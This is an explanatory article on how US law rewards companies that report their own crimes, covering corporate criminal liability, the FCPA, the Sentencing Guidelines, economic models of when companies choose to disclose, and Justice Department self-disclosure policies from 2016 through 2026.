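# Self-disclosure and cooperation credit: how the law rewards companies for reporting their own wrongdoing

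## When companies are punished for employees' crimes, and what leniency means

Voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own suspected wrongdoing to an authority that does not know of it and is not about to learn of it. Cooperation credit is leniency, in the charge or the penalty, that a company earns by helping an investigation, whether or not it reported first. US authorities have offered leniency for both since the 1970s because American law makes companies easy to convict, but the facts of a corporate crime are hard for outsiders to discover.

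### Liability for what employees do

A US company can be guilty of an employee's crime even if no director ordered it and the company's own rules forbade it. This doctrine is called *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". SEC Actions (2007), a securities-law site, ties its breadth to the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central v. United States*. Under the *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the Department of Justice's guidance on charging companies, federal prosecutors must prove that the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

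Courts have made the second requirement easy to meet. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that the employee at fault, who worked for a subsidiary, had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction anyway, because his rise within the company depended on the company's success. A company can be convicted even if it made no money from the crime. Having rules against the conduct does not protect it either. Two years earlier, the same court had held that a company can be guilty of its employees' antitrust violations even when they acted against express instructions.

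Under a rule this broad, almost any crime on the job could become a case against the employer. Hasnas (2014) concludes in *A context for evaluating Department of Justice policy* that this leaves federal prosecutors to choose which companies to charge. The Department of Justice gives them eleven factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, how far up the management it reached, the company's record, and what the company did once it found out. A single factor may override all the others. The guidance advises restraint where one rogue employee broke the law inside a company with a robust compliance program (the training, controls and internal reporting channels meant to prevent and catch crime). But it also leaves prosecutors free to charge "even the most cooperative corporation", and it gives companies no rights enforceable in court.

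### Five ways a case can end

From best to worst for the company, the usual outcomes are these:

1. A declination. Prosecutors decide not to charge a company that they could have charged.
2. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA). The company signs a contract, and prosecutors file no charge so long as it keeps the terms.
3. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors do file a charge, then drop it if the company keeps the terms.
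4. A guilty plea. The company admits the crime and carries a conviction, usually on terms it has negotiated.
5. A trial. An acquittal would of course beat everything above, but a company that loses has a conviction and no deal.

A single settlement can include both a guilty plea and a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), as one did in 2017, when the Dutch oil-services group SBM Offshore and its US subsidiary agreed to pay $238 million for foreign bribery.

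The money a company pays for wrongdoing takes two main forms, fines and disgorgement. A fine is a punishment, while disgorgement only takes back the profit from the wrongdoing. A company that disgorges and pays no fine is therefore in roughly the financial position it would have been in had it obeyed the law. Under the Justice Department's current policy, a declination brings no penalties, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and no monitor. A monitor is an outside expert who checks for a set period that the company is reforming.

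A company can also be debarred, which means losing government contracts, or, in medicine, excluded from federally funded health programs. For a company that depends on public money, this can be worse than any fine. Prosecutors have little control over it. The agency that awards the contracts decides, and if the company defrauded the government, prosecutors may not bargain away the agency's right to debar it.

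Non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) and deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) appeal to prosecutors and companies in large part because a conviction can hurt employees, pensioners and customers who had nothing to do with the crime. A declination, the Department of Justice concedes, may let a guilty company "escape without consequences". The agreements are meant to be a middle option that lets the company stay in business but allows prosecutors to go to court if it breaks its word. The department disfavors successive agreements with the same company.

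### Reporting, cooperating and remediating

Companies earn the better outcomes by doing three different things, and people often run them together.

Reporting means telling the authority first. The Department of Justice treats a disclosure as voluntary only if the company makes it promptly, before any imminent threat of exposure or investigation, and without an existing duty to disclose under a regulation, contract or earlier settlement.

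Cooperating means helping the investigation, whoever started it. The company starts with no credit and earns it gradually by handing over the facts its own inquiry found, locating and translating documents held abroad, and making employees available for interviews. Above all, it must identify everyone involved, whatever their rank. A company that chooses not to find out who was responsible, or withholds that information, gets no credit.

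Remediating means repair. The company disciplines the people responsible, pays back those it harmed, and fixes the controls that failed.

A company can do any of these without the others. It can report a crime and then drag its feet, or stay silent until the subpoena arrives and help fully from then on. Saul Ewing's *Happy Birthday FCPA* (2017), a law-firm briefing, describes three foreign-bribery cases from 2016 and early 2017 that show how the combinations played out:

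| Company | Reported | Cooperated and remediated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMT (storage tanks) | Yes | Yes | Declination |
| General Cable (wire and cable) | Yes | Yes | NPA; fine of about $20 million after a 50% reduction; disgorgement |
| Las Vegas Sands (casinos) | No | Yes | Penalty of about $7 million after a 25% reduction |

General Cable did everything HMT did, and reporting helped it, but it was still treated more harshly because its offense was more serious. HMT paid about $500,000 in bribes and made $2.7 million in profit from them, and its senior executives were apparently not involved. General Cable made illegal payments for ten years in at least five countries and earned more than $50 million from them, and some of its executives knowingly failed to put proper accounting controls in place.

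The discount is a percentage off a starting range that depends on the offense, so a small discount on a small case can leave a lower penalty than a large discount on a large one. Las Vegas Sands never reported its wrongdoing and paid less than General Cable, which did, but that doesn't show that staying silent is cheaper.

### Why authorities want the reports

HMT's scheme in Venezuela shows how hard bribery can be for an investigator to detect. HMT quoted its sales agent one price, and the agent quoted the customer, a state-owned oil company, a much higher one. When the customer paid, HMT passed the difference to the agent as commission and subcontracting fees, and the agent used it to bribe the customer's employees. On paper this was a sale and a commission. The only obvious oddity was that the agent wanted the money in bank accounts in places such as Panama and Curaçao, and only someone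 with access to HMT's payment records could have noticed it.

Even when prosecutors learn of such a scheme, it can be hard to investigate. According to the Department of Justice, several departments may share authority for a decision, records and staff may be spread across several countries, and the people who knew may have moved, retired or lost their jobs by the time anyone looks. A company can search its own email and question its own staff long before a foreign court answers a request for help.

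The liability rule gives the company a reason to identify the employees responsible. If one of five executives approved a bribe, prosecutors may be able to convict the company without proving which one did. But if the company can tell them, they may agree to settle for something short of an indictment. Those names are a large part of what the government wants. Its stated aims in rewarding reports are to learn of crimes it might otherwise have missed, to prosecute the individuals behind them, and to get companies to fix their problems quickly. A company's settlement normally does not protect its employees from prosecution.

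### The SEC's program of the 1970s and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The practice of offering companies leniency for reporting their own wrongdoing took shape after Watergate. In 1973 the special prosecutor's work led to charges against several companies and executives for making illegal political contributions with corporate money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wanted to know how the companies had hidden the payments. Its staff found that companies had falsified their books and kept secret slush funds, some of which they had also used to pay foreign officials. The SEC alleged that one fund at the General Tire and Rubber Company held as much as $3.9 million.

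By May 1976 the SEC had taken fourteen companies to court and had about 25 more investigations open. The problem was too big to handle by suing one company at a time, so the agency invited companies to come forward. The SEC's *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) sets out what it asked of them. People who had no part in the payments were to investigate the previous five years, if possible under a committee of directors who were not also executives. The board was to issue a policy ending the practice. The company was then to publish the material facts in a filing and give the SEC's enforcement staff access to the full report and the underlying documents.

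The SEC wrote that taking part did not protect the company from a lawsuit but did make one less likely. The deal is still roughly the same, though later authorities have set firmer figures for the benefit.

Eighty-nine companies had disclosed questionable or illegal payments by April 21, 1976. That is not the number the program persuaded to disclose, because many companies published what they thought proper without consulting the SEC, and all of them had seen the agency sue others.

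The SEC relied mainly on concealment from shareholders in these cases, because no US statute yet banned bribing a foreign official as such. The following year, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which did. The act, enacted on December 19, 1977, has two parts.

The first is the bribery ban. The version for listed companies, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, makes it a crime to corruptly pay, offer, promise or authorize anything of value to a foreign official. An offer is a crime even if no money changes hands. The ban applies to the company and its officers, directors, employees and agents, and parallel sections cover other US businesses and some foreign persons. The payment or offer must be intended to win or keep business. Prosecutors count the staff of a state-owned company as officials, as the HMT case shows.

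The second part deals with the slush funds by requiring listed companies to keep accurate books and records. A bribe entered as a "commission" can therefore break the law twice, once as a bribe and again as a false entry. The Justice Department and the SEC share enforcement, and Saul Ewing put the average sanction in 2016 at about $79 million.

### Defense contractors, 1986

The next experiment concerned fraud against the government. In June 1986, *Conduct and Accountability*, a report by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management (1986), opened with a chapter on how military contractors should govern themselves. A month later the Defense Department began a Voluntary Disclosure Program. To qualify, a contractor could not be coming forward because the government was about to catch it, and it had to correct the problem promptly and cooperate fully. It could then expect to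 pay less than triple damages, to have any suspension from contracting delayed until the investigation was over, and to settle with the various agencies in a coordinated way. The Department of Defense (1990) said that this was "not an amnesty or immunity program".

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later reviewed the program in *DOD Procurement* (1996) and counted 325 disclosures from 138 contractors between 1986 and September 1994. Large firms used the program far more than small ones. Of the top 100 contractors, 48 made 222 of the disclosures, while only 90 of the more than 32,000 others made any. The Defense Department credited the program with recovering $290 million, which GAO thought too high, partly because $75 million of it was money the government later paid the contractor in full. The government recovered nothing in 52 of 129 closed cases.

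Low recoveries do not prove that the program failed. A contractor may well report small matters early, and the Defense Department also valued the program for encouraging companies to police themselves. It is more telling that the Defense Department admitted some contractors that the Justice Department believed had come forward only because they were about to be found out. The two departments still disagreed about such cases a decade after the program began. Cooperation was also uneven. A Justice Department official said that few companies handed over all their notes of witness interviews. An official at one company that had made a disclosure destroyed the related records and went to jail.

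### The 1991 Sentencing Guidelines

Each program covered only one kind of wrongdoing. The Sentencing Guidelines for organizations, which took effect on November 1, 1991, extended the idea to federal criminal law generally. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, trace them to a complaint in Congress that white-collar offenders could write off small fines as a cost of doing business. The US Sentencing Commission, which drafts the rules that federal judges use, first considered basing corporate fines either on how blameworthy the company was or on how much harm it did and how likely it was to be caught. The scheme it adopted also rewards companies for policing themselves.

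Four things raise a company's "culpability score", which feeds into the fine: management's involvement in or tolerance of the crime, a prior record, violation of a court order, and obstruction of justice. The score falls if the company has an effective compliance program, or if it reports itself, cooperates or accepts responsibility. A company that reports itself before any government investigation, cooperates and accepts responsibility gets the full five points off.

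Grilli and colleagues found that only 1.5 percent of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021 received the five-point reduction, and eleven got credit for their compliance program. Companies may report more often than these figures suggest, because sentencing comes after conviction and the figures leave out any company that reported and won a declination or an NPA. About 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small are less likely to have a compliance department to find the crime.

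A company that reports its own wrongdoing therefore has more to gain from avoiding charges than from a reduced sentence. In 1991, prosecutors had no department-wide written criteria for deciding when not to charge a company. The Justice Department issued its first criteria in 1999, and its 2016 Pilot Program offered specific rewards for reporting foreign bribery. On March 10, 2026, it released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy for criminal cases.

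## How a company weighs reporting against silence

Leniency brings in reports only if a company that finds a crime expects to do better by reporting it than by keeping quiet. Economists and legal scholars have modeled this choice since the early 1990s, usually assuming that the company wants to keep its costs down. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), companies run in the interest of their shareholders will report only if the shareholders benefit.

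### The break-even chance of getting caught

A company that reports pays a fairly predictable price. If it stays silent it may pay nothing, or it may pay far more. It therefore has to estimate *p*, the chance that the authorities will find out without its help. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

cost of reporting < *p* × cost of getting caught.

Suppose a company has discovered a bribery scheme, and prosecutors will waive the whole fine if it reports. Reporting still costs it $55 million: $20 million in profits to hand over, $15 million for the investigation and new controls, and $20 million to settle lawsuits by shareholders and customers. If it stays silent and gets caught, it pays all of that plus a $75 million fine, or $130 million in total. Silence is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 55/130, or about 42%.

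The secret is most likely to get out through the people who know it. Suppose each of them has an independent 3% chance of exposing the scheme, whether by calling the authorities, talking to a journalist or forwarding an email by mistake. The probability that all *n* of them keep the secret is 0.97ⁿ, so the probability that the scheme is exposed is *p* = 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance that each exposes it | *p* | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
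|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.26 | $34 million | Silence |
| 20 | 3% | 0.46 | $59 million | Reporting |
| 10 | 6% | 0.46 | $60 million | Reporting |

If each person who knows about the wrongdoing has a 3% chance of talking, the company switches to reporting once 19 people know. Doubling each person's chance of talking has about the same effect as doubling the number of people who know, which is part of the case for paying whistleblowers.

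The true *p* may be well below 0.26, because that figure assumes independence, and ten executives who would all go to prison together share a strong reason to keep quiet. The company also has to guess at *p*, since even researchers have only limited evidence on how much corporate crime comes to light.

### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a discount for confessing need not make crime more attractive.

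In the basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and the gain from it varies from person to person. An authority examines people at random, with probability *p*, and fines the offenders it finds an amount *s*. Examinations cost money. A person offends if the gain is at least the expected fine, *ps*. With a fine of $100 million and a one-in-five chance of examination, the expected fine is $20 million.

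Now the authority lets offenders confess and pay a smaller sum, *r*, instead. They will confess if *r* is no more than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* at exactly *ps*, offending costs $20 million on average whether or not the offender confesses, so the same people offend as before. But the authority now has to examine only those who did not confess, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. The discount is 80% because an offender who keeps quiet has an 80% chance of paying nothing.

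Self-reporting has other benefits. An offender who dislikes risk is better off paying $20 million for certain than risking a $100 million penalty. The authority can also threaten silent offenders with prison yet imprison fewer people, because most offenders would rather confess and pay.

How much an enforcement authority saves when offenders report themselves depends on how it would otherwise have caught them. Police who watch a road for illegal turns would have to be there even if some drivers confessed. Rewarding self-reporting is much better suited to hidden corporate crime, because finding it takes a separate, expensive investigation of each company.

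Kaplow and Shavell also explain why many offenders don't confess. Some underestimate the risk of getting caught or don't know that they broke the law. Others know that their own risk is unusually low. The discount for confessing may also be too small. In 1994 they thought that real discounts were often modest even where punishment was far from certain.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

Unlike the offenders in that model, who mostly know what they have done, a company often has to find out what its employees did, and the law can give it a reason not to investigate. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made this argument about strict liability, which, like the American rule, applies no matter how hard the company tried to prevent the crime.

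Monitoring employees has two effects on what a company can expect to pay. It discourages some of them from breaking the law, which lowers the bill. But it also makes it likelier that the government will learn of the crimes that still happen, which raises the bill. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect, and give an example in which the second is larger:

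- Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each offense with probability 1/5. At a fine of *F* per offense, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*.
- With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2. The company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of the monitoring.

Monitoring would prevent two crimes, but the company is better off without it. A heavier fine strengthens the incentive not to monitor, because the gap between 1.5*F* and *F* grows with *F*.

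The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring stopped three of the five offenses and raised the chance of detection only to 1/3, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of *F* and would have some reason to monitor. But preventing three crimes would save it only a third of *F*, so it would tend to spend too little on monitoring.

The liability enhancement effect is a practical worry because a company can't easily keep its findings from prosecutors, who can subpoena its records. US companies have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. Arlen and Kraakman cite the securities firm Princeton Newport as an example. The government used the firm's trading records to identify a suspect employee, and later found evidence against the firm in its documents and taped phone calls.

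An internal inquiry also increases the number of people who know about the wrongdoing. In the table, the company with ten people who know has an expected cost of $34 million. If it brings in ten more managers, auditors and technicians to investigate, and they are as likely to talk as the first ten, *p* rises to 0.46 and reporting, at $55 million, becomes its cheapest option. The inquiry would therefore raise its expected cost by $21 million. A company that foresees this has a reason not to investigate, to weigh against whatever it would gain by stopping the bribes.

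A company wants its employees to believe that it will report anyone who breaks the law, but a related problem weakens this threat. Under strict liability, reporting a crime that has already happened can't prevent it and only adds to what the company owes. Employees can work this out and may ignore the threat. A reputation for reporting would help, but it is hard to build because employees seldom know what the company has found, so they can't see whether it reports it.

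Lawmakers could try to solve this by barring prosecutors from using a company's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt this would work, because a company would have to trust the authorities to ignore what it had told them and build their case from scratch. A stricter rule that kept the findings out of every proceeding would also protect the guilty employees.

### How large the discount has to be

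Arlen and Kraakman propose holding the company liable for every crime but fining it much less if it monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found.

The lower fine should equal the harm done divided by the chance that the government learns of a crime when companies police themselves well. If each crime does $10 million of harm and the government learns of half of them, the fine is $20 million. On average, the company then pays for all the harm it does, including from crimes the government never learns of.

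The higher fine must meet two conditions. First, a company that has found a crime must have reason to report it. This requires the lower fine to be no more than *g* times the higher one, where *g* is the chance that the government will also find the crime. In the example, *g* is 80% and the lower fine is $20 million, so the higher fine must be at least $25 million. Second, monitoring must be worthwhile. A company that monitors expects three crimes, half of which are detected. At $20 million for each detected crime, it expects to pay $30 million in fines plus the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects five crimes, one of which is detected, so it expects to pay one higher fine. The higher fine must therefore be at least $30 million plus the cost of monitoring, which also meets the first condition.

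An 80% chance of discovery is high. At 20%, the fine for silence would have to be five times the fine for reporting ($100 million against $20 million) for the expected fines to be equal. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, applied this kind of test to the 1991 Sentencing Guidelines and concluded that they often gave large companies a reason to keep quiet.

A company with at least 5,000 employees whose senior managers took part in the crime starts with a minimum fine of 2.0 times a base amount. If it reports, cooperates and accepts responsibility, the minimum falls to 1.0 times the base. If it stays silent, gets caught and then cooperates and accepts responsibility, the minimum still falls to 1.6 times the base. If the company considers only the fine, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is above 1.0 ÷ 1.6, or about 63%. A company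 that starts with a middling culpability score of five can cut its minimum fine by 95% with the same three steps. The guidelines thus offered the least to large companies with guilty managers, and Arlen regards their crimes as among the hardest to detect without help.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* credits the 1994 and 1997 articles with helping bring about today's deferred and non-prosecution agreements, which reward companies much more than a reduced fine does.

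If the reward is all-or-nothing, a company that thinks it has already failed one condition, perhaps because its monitoring was poor, has no reason to meet the others. Where that is likely, Arlen and Kraakman prefer partial credit for each duty a company performs.

Prosecutors also can't waive the claims of shareholders, customers or foreign governments, and a company that reports may give all of them evidence. In the worked example, reporting still costs $55 million after prosecutors waive the entire fine, and the break-even chance is 0.42. If they waived only half the fine, reporting would cost $92.5 million and the break-even chance would be 0.71. To push it below 0.42, they would have to raise the fine for silence. Even doubling that fine to $150 million would leave the break-even chance at 0.27, slightly too high to persuade the company where ten people know.

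### The people who decide

In practice, executives and directors decide whether a company reports, and some of them may be guilty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* distinguishes two ways a guilty manager can suffer: indirectly, when the company's punishment lowers the value of any shares the manager owns, and directly, through prosecution.

For a guilty executive, personal punishment is likely to matter far more than the company's savings from reporting. In the worked example, when 20 people know of the bribes, reporting saves the shareholders about $4.3 million on average. An executive with 1% of the shares gains $43,000 of that, but reporting also gives prosecutors evidence that could send the executive to prison. Even waiving the company's entire fine would hardly change the executive's incentives.

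An executive can have this conflict without having paid a bribe. Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, use the term "policing agency costs" for cases in which managers fail to deter or report wrongdoing because they benefit personally from tolerating it or from weak controls. For example, a sales director whose bonus depends on a corrupt contract has a personal reason not to report it. Arlen and Kahan argue that prosecutors should use settlements to impose new internal duties on a company only when it has this problem, and should impose only duties that address it.

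One response is to take the decision about reporting away from people with something to hide, as the SEC tried to do in the 1970s by asking for investigations led by outside directors. Another is to give individuals their own incentives, such as liability for supervisors or payments to employees who report. Arlen and Kraakman think the problem may require measures of this kind rather than a better-designed corporate fine. Innocent managers whose pay depends on profits may also push for disclosure if silence puts those profits at risk.

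Authorities could instead extend leniency to executives. Angelucci and Han observe that corporate reporting schemes often protect the employees involved, though US settlements normally don't. Such protection makes a guilty executive more willing to report, but authorities give up some of the individual prosecutions that the reports were meant to make possible.

### The value of waiting

A company that stays silent today can still report next month, but it can't take back a report it has made. Waiting is therefore more attractive than the simple formula implies, because the formula treats the decision as one the company makes once.

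Suppose 20 people know, so that *p* is 0.46 and the company ought to report. Suppose also that half of all exposures come with a warning, such as a resignation letter or a journalist's call, that leaves just enough time to report first and get the full discount. If the company waits, there is a 0.46 chance that it will have to pay, either $55 million if it is warned in time or $130 million if it isn't. The expected cost is about $42 million, less than the $55 million it would pay by reporting now. Silence is cheaper as long as a timely warning comes in more than about 13% of cases.

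This is a good reason for authorities to insist on promptness and to refuse credit for a voluntary report once exposure is imminent. Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar rule through different reasoning. Their discount is large when the police have little evidence and shrinks as the evidence builds up, so an offender who waits until the case is stronger gets a smaller discount. However, a company that has missed a sharp deadline has less reason to come forward at all.

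A company may also delay reporting because it needs time to investigate, and not only as a strategy. When a suspicious payment first turns up, the company may not know whether anyone committed a crime.

### When leniency makes crime cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell's discount leaves deterrence unchanged because it exactly matches each offender's chance of getting caught. Real authorities don't know that chance, and it differs from company to company.

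Suppose two companies each face a $100 million penalty if caught. Company A has hidden its scheme well and has a 20% chance of getting caught, while Company B has a 60% chance. With no leniency, their expected penalties are $20 million and $60 million. To get a report from A, the authority has to offer a penalty of $20 million or less. If it makes the same offer to everyone, B takes it too, and B's expected penalty falls by at least $40 million. A scheme worth $40 million to B is now profitable, though the expected $60 million penalty would have deterred it. Generous leniency brings in more reports partly by making the offense cheaper for companies that were likely to get caught anyway.

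The authority can avoid this by keeping the offer the same and raising the penalty for silence. If the penalty for getting caught were $300 million, A would report at $60 million, and B would expect to pay as much as before. Arlen and Kraakman's two fines rest on the same idea. Raising the penalty stops working once it exceeds what the company can pay.

Under the two fines, even a company that did everything right would pay a substantial sum. Today, a company that receives a declination usually pays less than that, because it owes disgorgement but no fine. It returns the profits from the schemes it reports but keeps the profits from the schemes nobody finds, so crime can remain profitable on average. Lawsuits and lost customers may make up some of the difference. Paying companies to report would be worse, because a company could then profit from both the crime and the report.

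The strongest reason to accept lower corporate penalties is that reports help prosecutors convict individuals. The risk that their employer will give prosecutors the evidence may deter employees from breaking the law for a bonus more than a corporate fine would. The bargain therefore depends on prosecutors charging the people companies identify. If they seldom do, companies still receive lower penalties, but employees have little reason to fear prosecution.

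Managers' pay complicates this further, because shareholders and boards set it. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) models pay and law enforcement together and finds that managers' contracts often undermine penalties on both the company and the managers. Discounts for self-reporting can then increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. A board that expects a discount has less reason to stop rewarding the sales figures that bribes produce.

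## The US Justice Department's offer not to prosecute companies that report

For almost four decades after Congress banned foreign bribery, a company that confessed to it could not know what it would get in return. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely informal process in which companies came forward hoping for leniency and could judge how much to expect only from past settlements. Since 2016 the Justice Department has published its terms and revised them several times, mostly to make the reward larger or easier to predict.

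### From a bribery pilot to a department-wide policy

In April 2016 the department's Criminal Division launched the FCPA Pilot Program, which covered only foreign bribery. A company became eligible for a declination if it reported voluntarily, cooperated fully, remediated and gave up its profits from the bribery. Prosecutors could still refuse to grant one, for example if top executives had taken part, if the profit was large for a company of that size, or if the company had a record of misconduct. In that case, the company could still get up to 50% off the bottom of the fine range in the Sentencing Guidelines. A company that had not reported voluntarily could get at most 25% off, even if it cooperated fully.

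The first declinations went to Akamai Technologies, an internet company, and Nortek, a maker of building products, in June 2016. That October, the aircraft maker Embraer received a 20% reduction in its penalty and agreed to pay more than $107 million. It had cooperated but had not reported its own wrongdoing or fully remediated it.

In November 2017 the department made the program permanent as the FCPA Corporate Enforcement Policy. The policy added a presumption that prosecutors would decline to charge companies that met the conditions, unless aggravating circumstances justified charges.

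The Criminal Division extended the policy to all its corporate cases in January 2023 and raised both discounts. It also made a declination possible for companies with aggravating circumstances if they reported "immediately", already had an effective compliance program that had helped find the crime, and cooperated and remediated to an "extraordinary" degree. The policy defined neither "immediately" nor "extraordinary", so a repeat offender could not tell in advance whether it would qualify.

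The larger discount for companies that cooperated without a qualifying report was also hard to earn in full. Andrews and colleagues found that no such company got the maximum 50% in a foreign-bribery settlement under the 2023 policy. The chemical maker Albemarle got 45% after it fired 11 employees, withheld bonuses from 16 and stopped using sales agents.

In May 2025 the Criminal Division replaced the presumption with a promise that it "will decline" to prosecute a company that meets every condition. It also created the near-miss agreement for companies that narrowly fail to meet them all. On March 10, 2026, the department adopted a similar policy, the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), for all its offices. The CEP replaced those offices' separate policies, apparently including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had announced two weeks earlier. It doesn't cover antitrust crimes, which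 remain under their own leniency program.

| Version | Company that meets every condition | Company that reports but gets no declination | Company that cooperates fully without reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | May get a declination | Up to 50% off | Up to 25% off |
| November 2017 | Presumption of a declination | 50% off | Up to 25% off |
| January 2023 | Presumption of a declination | Up to 75% off | Up to 50% off |
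| May 2025 | Declination | 75% off, with an NPA | Up to 50% off |
| March 2026 | Declination | 50–75% off, with an NPA | Up to 50% off |

### What counts as voluntary and timely

The Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (May 2025) defines the main terms. The 2026 CEP keeps most of those definitions, and the law firm Paul Weiss describes the changes in its briefing *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

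A report counts as voluntary only if the department did not already know of the crime. A company can fail this test without realizing it. When AAR, an aviation services company, reported bribery, it did not know that the government was already aware of the matter. An independent source had alerted the department, and foreign media had reported irregularities, so AAR's report did not qualify.

The company must also tell criminal prosecutors. A report only to a regulator, a state government or a civil enforcement agency generally doesn't qualify, though prosecutors can make an exception for a company that acted in good faith. Under the 2026 CEP, a good-faith report to one office within the department still counts if another office takes over the case.

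The company must report within a "reasonably prompt time" after becoming aware of the misconduct, and must show that it did, but there is no fixed deadline. According to Andrews and colleagues, a department official said in 2023 that most companies that had reported within about six months had met the test. Albemarle reported about nine months after obtaining evidence, which prosecutors found too slow. If an employee has complained internally, a special rule protects the company even if the employee reaches the department first, but gives it at most 120 days to report.

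The department encourages companies to report before they have finished investigating, or even if they never investigate. This reduces the delay, but a company that reports early commits itself before it knows how serious the crime is, and therefore whether it can expect a declination. Since March 2026, prosecutors have had to tell a company "as soon as practicable" whether it is eligible, but by then the company has already reported.

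### Cooperation and remediation

Full cooperation requires a company to volunteer relevant facts that prosecutors haven't asked for. The company must tell them which witness or document each fact came from, and must share what it learns while its investigation is still going on. If it knows that someone else has relevant evidence, it must point prosecutors to it.

Two of the requirements can be awkward in practice. First, prosecutors may ask the company to delay interviewing a witness until they have done so themselves. The 2026 CEP allows such requests only for a specific investigative purpose, and the company may still take steps the law requires if it gives notice. Second, a company that says a foreign privacy law stops it from handing over documents held abroad must prove this and suggest a lawful alternative. The policy does not require companies to give up attorney-client privilege.

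To remediate, a company must work out why the crime happened and fix the cause. It must discipline the employees responsible and the supervisors who failed to oversee them. It must also keep its business records, which includes controlling employees' use of personal phones and disappearing messages. The department judges a company's compliance program against its size and risks. Since 2026 the department has also had to consider a company's size, sophistication and finances when judging cooperation, which should help smaller firms that can't afford a large investigation.

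Prosecutors must now explain in each settlement why the company received the credit it did. Over time, these explanations could give companies better evidence of what cooperation is worth than the policy's percentages do.

### Aggravating circumstances and acquired companies

A company that does all of this can still lose the guaranteed declination because of aggravating circumstances. These include how serious the offense was, how egregious or widespread it was within the company, how much harm it did, and the company's criminal record. Prosecutors may still decline to prosecute after weighing these circumstances against the company's report, cooperation and remediation.

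The department has changed its rules on repeat offenders several times. In 2022 it told prosecutors to focus on criminal settlements from the previous ten years and civil or regulatory ones from the previous five, by any company in the same corporate group. The May 2025 policy counted only criminal cases from the last five years that involved the same entity and similar misconduct. The 2026 CEP counts any criminal case from the last five years, and any criminal case involving similar misconduct regardless of age. A company that settled a bribery case in 2012 and finds new bribes in 2026 therefore has an aggravating circumstance that it would not have had a year earlier.

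The earlier policies also listed involvement by executive management and a significant profit as aggravating circumstances. The May 2025 text lists neither, although prosecutors could presumably still consider both when they assess how serious the offense was.

A company may also become liable for a crime by buying the business that committed it. The department has a separate policy for crimes that a buyer discovers through its checks before or after the purchase. As announced in October 2023, the policy gives a buyer a presumption of a declination if the buyer reports the crime within six months of closing the deal and fixes the problem within a year. Prosecutors can adjust both deadlines. Without such a rule, a buyer with a good compliance program would have a reason to avoid buying companies that lack one.

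### What each tier costs

The Justice Department's summary, *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, divides cases into three tiers. Companies that meet every condition get a declination and pay no fine. Companies that cooperated and remediated fully, but reported in a way that didn't qualify or had aggravating circumstances, can get a near-miss agreement. This carries a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the Guidelines range, a term of less than three years and no monitor. Prosecutors can withhold it if there are several aggravating circumstances or a particularly egregious one. In all other cases, prosecutors choose the outcome and can reduce the fine by at most 50%, as LexBlog notes.

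Suppose a company made a $20 million profit through bribery. The Guidelines calculation starts from a base fine, which in this case is also $20 million. The company's culpability score of 6 sets a minimum multiplier of 1.2 and a maximum of 2.4, so the fine range is $24 million to $48 million. The company also gives up the profit.

| Outcome | Fine | Fine plus profit |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | $20 million |
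| Near-miss agreement | $6–12 million | $26–32 million |
| Prosecutors' choice, after full cooperation and remediation | $12–24 million | $32–44 million |
| Prosecutors' choice, other cases | $12–48 million | $32–68 million |

The third row is based on prosecutors starting from the low end of the range, which is the presumption in the May 2025 text for companies that cooperate and remediate fully.

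Under the May 2025 policy, a near-miss agreement brought a fixed 75% discount and a $6 million fine, half the lowest fine a company could hope for without reporting. Now a company that reports too late might, at worst, pay $12 million, the same as a company in the lowest tier that never reported but cooperated superbly. The late reporter would still be better off in other ways, because it gets an NPA and no monitor, while the other company could face charges.

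Holding the score at 6 also understates the reward for some companies. Under the Guidelines, a timely report lowers the score by three more points than cooperating and accepting responsibility alone. If a company reported in time but missed a declination because of aggravating circumstances, its score could fall to 3. Its fine range would then start at $12 million, and its near-miss fine would be $3 million to $6 million.

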